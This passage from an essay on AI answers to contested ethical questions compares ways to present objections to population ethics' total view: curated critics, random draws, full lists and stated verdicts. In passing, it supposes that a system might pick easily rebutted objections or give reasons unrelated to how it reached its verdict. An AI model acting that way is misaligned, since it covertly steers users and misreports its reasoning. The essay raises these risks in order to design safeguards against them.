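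A builder can still steer users by choosing which sincere critic to quote. A sincere but confused critic of the total view might complain only about crowding, and the reader would take this as the critics' best objection. It is safer to let several critics choose who speaks for them, or approve the final wording. This takes specialists' time for every claim, so it suits questions that many people ask. A prewritten objection also can't respond to the user's own reasons.

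### Random draws and full lists

Drawing the objection at random from an audited pool prevents the system from choosing one because the user will dismiss it. It also makes the evidence easier to interpret, since the reader knows that nobody deliberately picked a weak objection. No experiment has compared this design with the others.

Choosing the objection at random stops the builder from steering readers, but it makes their final confidence depend on luck. With an equal chance of each objection, the reader in the earlier table who was 75% confident in the total view would end at 33%, 60% or 73%. A third of such readers would see only the measurement objection. A builder can reduce the effect of luck by drawing only from objections with at least half the measured strength of the strongest one. With the strengths used in the earlier audit example, that would leave the Repugnant Conclusion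 and the point about having more children. The label should state the rule, for example "chosen at random from the objections that specialists rated highest".

Showing the whole ranked list also removes the draw. Twelve objections of 40 words each take about two minutes to read, while one takes about ten seconds. Many people will stop early, so what they see still depends on the ranking. A long list can also mislead newcomers. Someone who sees 12 objections to the total view and none to its rivals may conclude that the total view has unusually serious problems, when every theory in population ethics faces many objections.

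The list can be useful even if few readers finish it, because a critic, journalist or rival company can check it for them. The designs can also be combined. Philosophers who reject the total view could write the objections, other specialists could rank them, and the chatbot could draw one from the top group and link to the rest.

### Stating a verdict openly

A system could instead write, "I think the total view is probably right, for these reasons." The reader then knows which way the answer leans and can allow for it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people easily mistake AI advice for neutral reason or scientific consensus, even in ethics and politics, where no single neutral position exists. Stating the verdict openly at least identifies it as one position among several.

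Openness doesn't make an answer less influential. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by about half a step on a five-step scale, although an AI told to persuade will push harder than one that only states a view. The reasons a model gives for its verdict can also be selective, or have little to do with how it reached that verdict. Before displaying a verdict, a builder should check that the model gives the same one when the question is reworded, because otherwise the system has no settled view to disclose.

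A verdict may also drive away people who disagree with it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, 7,434 Americans rated answers about 20 disputed policies. On a converted scale from 0 to 1, their approval was about 0.75 for answers that argued for their own side and about 0.48 for answers that argued for the other side. Balanced answers scored 0.68 to 0.69 with both sides. Some people objected to balance itself. On abortion, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26 points lower than their approval of an answer on their side. The one-sided answers argued for a position without declaring a verdict, and approval does not measure accuracy.

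### What the dispute over neutrality is about

Defenders of imperfect balance argue that readers are usually better off seeing a mediocre objection than none, because one-sided advice leaves them exposed whenever it is wrong. The debate experiments support this argument when an advocate trying to win makes the opposing case, but they offer less support when the arguing model chooses an objection it can easily answer.

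Those who prefer the system to state its verdict openly reply that apparent neutrality hides the lean that readers most need to know about. A flawed attempt at balance may be worse than plain advocacy if it makes people stop looking for what is missing. This argument is strongest when the system has a stable view and a good record on the subject. It is weaker in population ethics, where nobody can calculate how often a model's verdicts are right.

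*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can be fully neutral, because the midpoint between two political views is itself a political view and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human raters add further biases. But neutrality comes in degrees, so the researchers propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer is fair but unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view informs people but can overwhelm them and make poor views look credible. Labelling an answer as biased lets users judge for themselves but leaves the bias in place.

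Fisher and colleagues also suggest relying on AI systems with a variety of leanings, so that no single one dominates. However, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the same quarter of a political map. Other work does find that Chinese and Western models differ over how centralised government should be.

These positions are closer than they sound. Everyone can accept that something always selects the arguments, and Fisher and colleagues include an openly labelled verdict among their ways to approximate neutrality. Part of the remaining disagreement is about how often a system's verdicts are right on a given kind of question, and whether readers discount a declared lean or defer to it, which are both factual questions. An experiment could test how readers respond to a declared lean by giving people the same arguments with and without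 a stated verdict.

The choice also depends on what the answer is for. A reliable system should state its conclusion if the aim is accurate belief, but if the aim is for people to reach their own conclusions, they need the best opposing case even when the system is confident. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* has a third aim, to keep a source of information that opposing groups all trust. A builder who hasn't chosen between these aims can't tell whether a safeguard is working, because the same answer about the total view could meet one aim and fail another.
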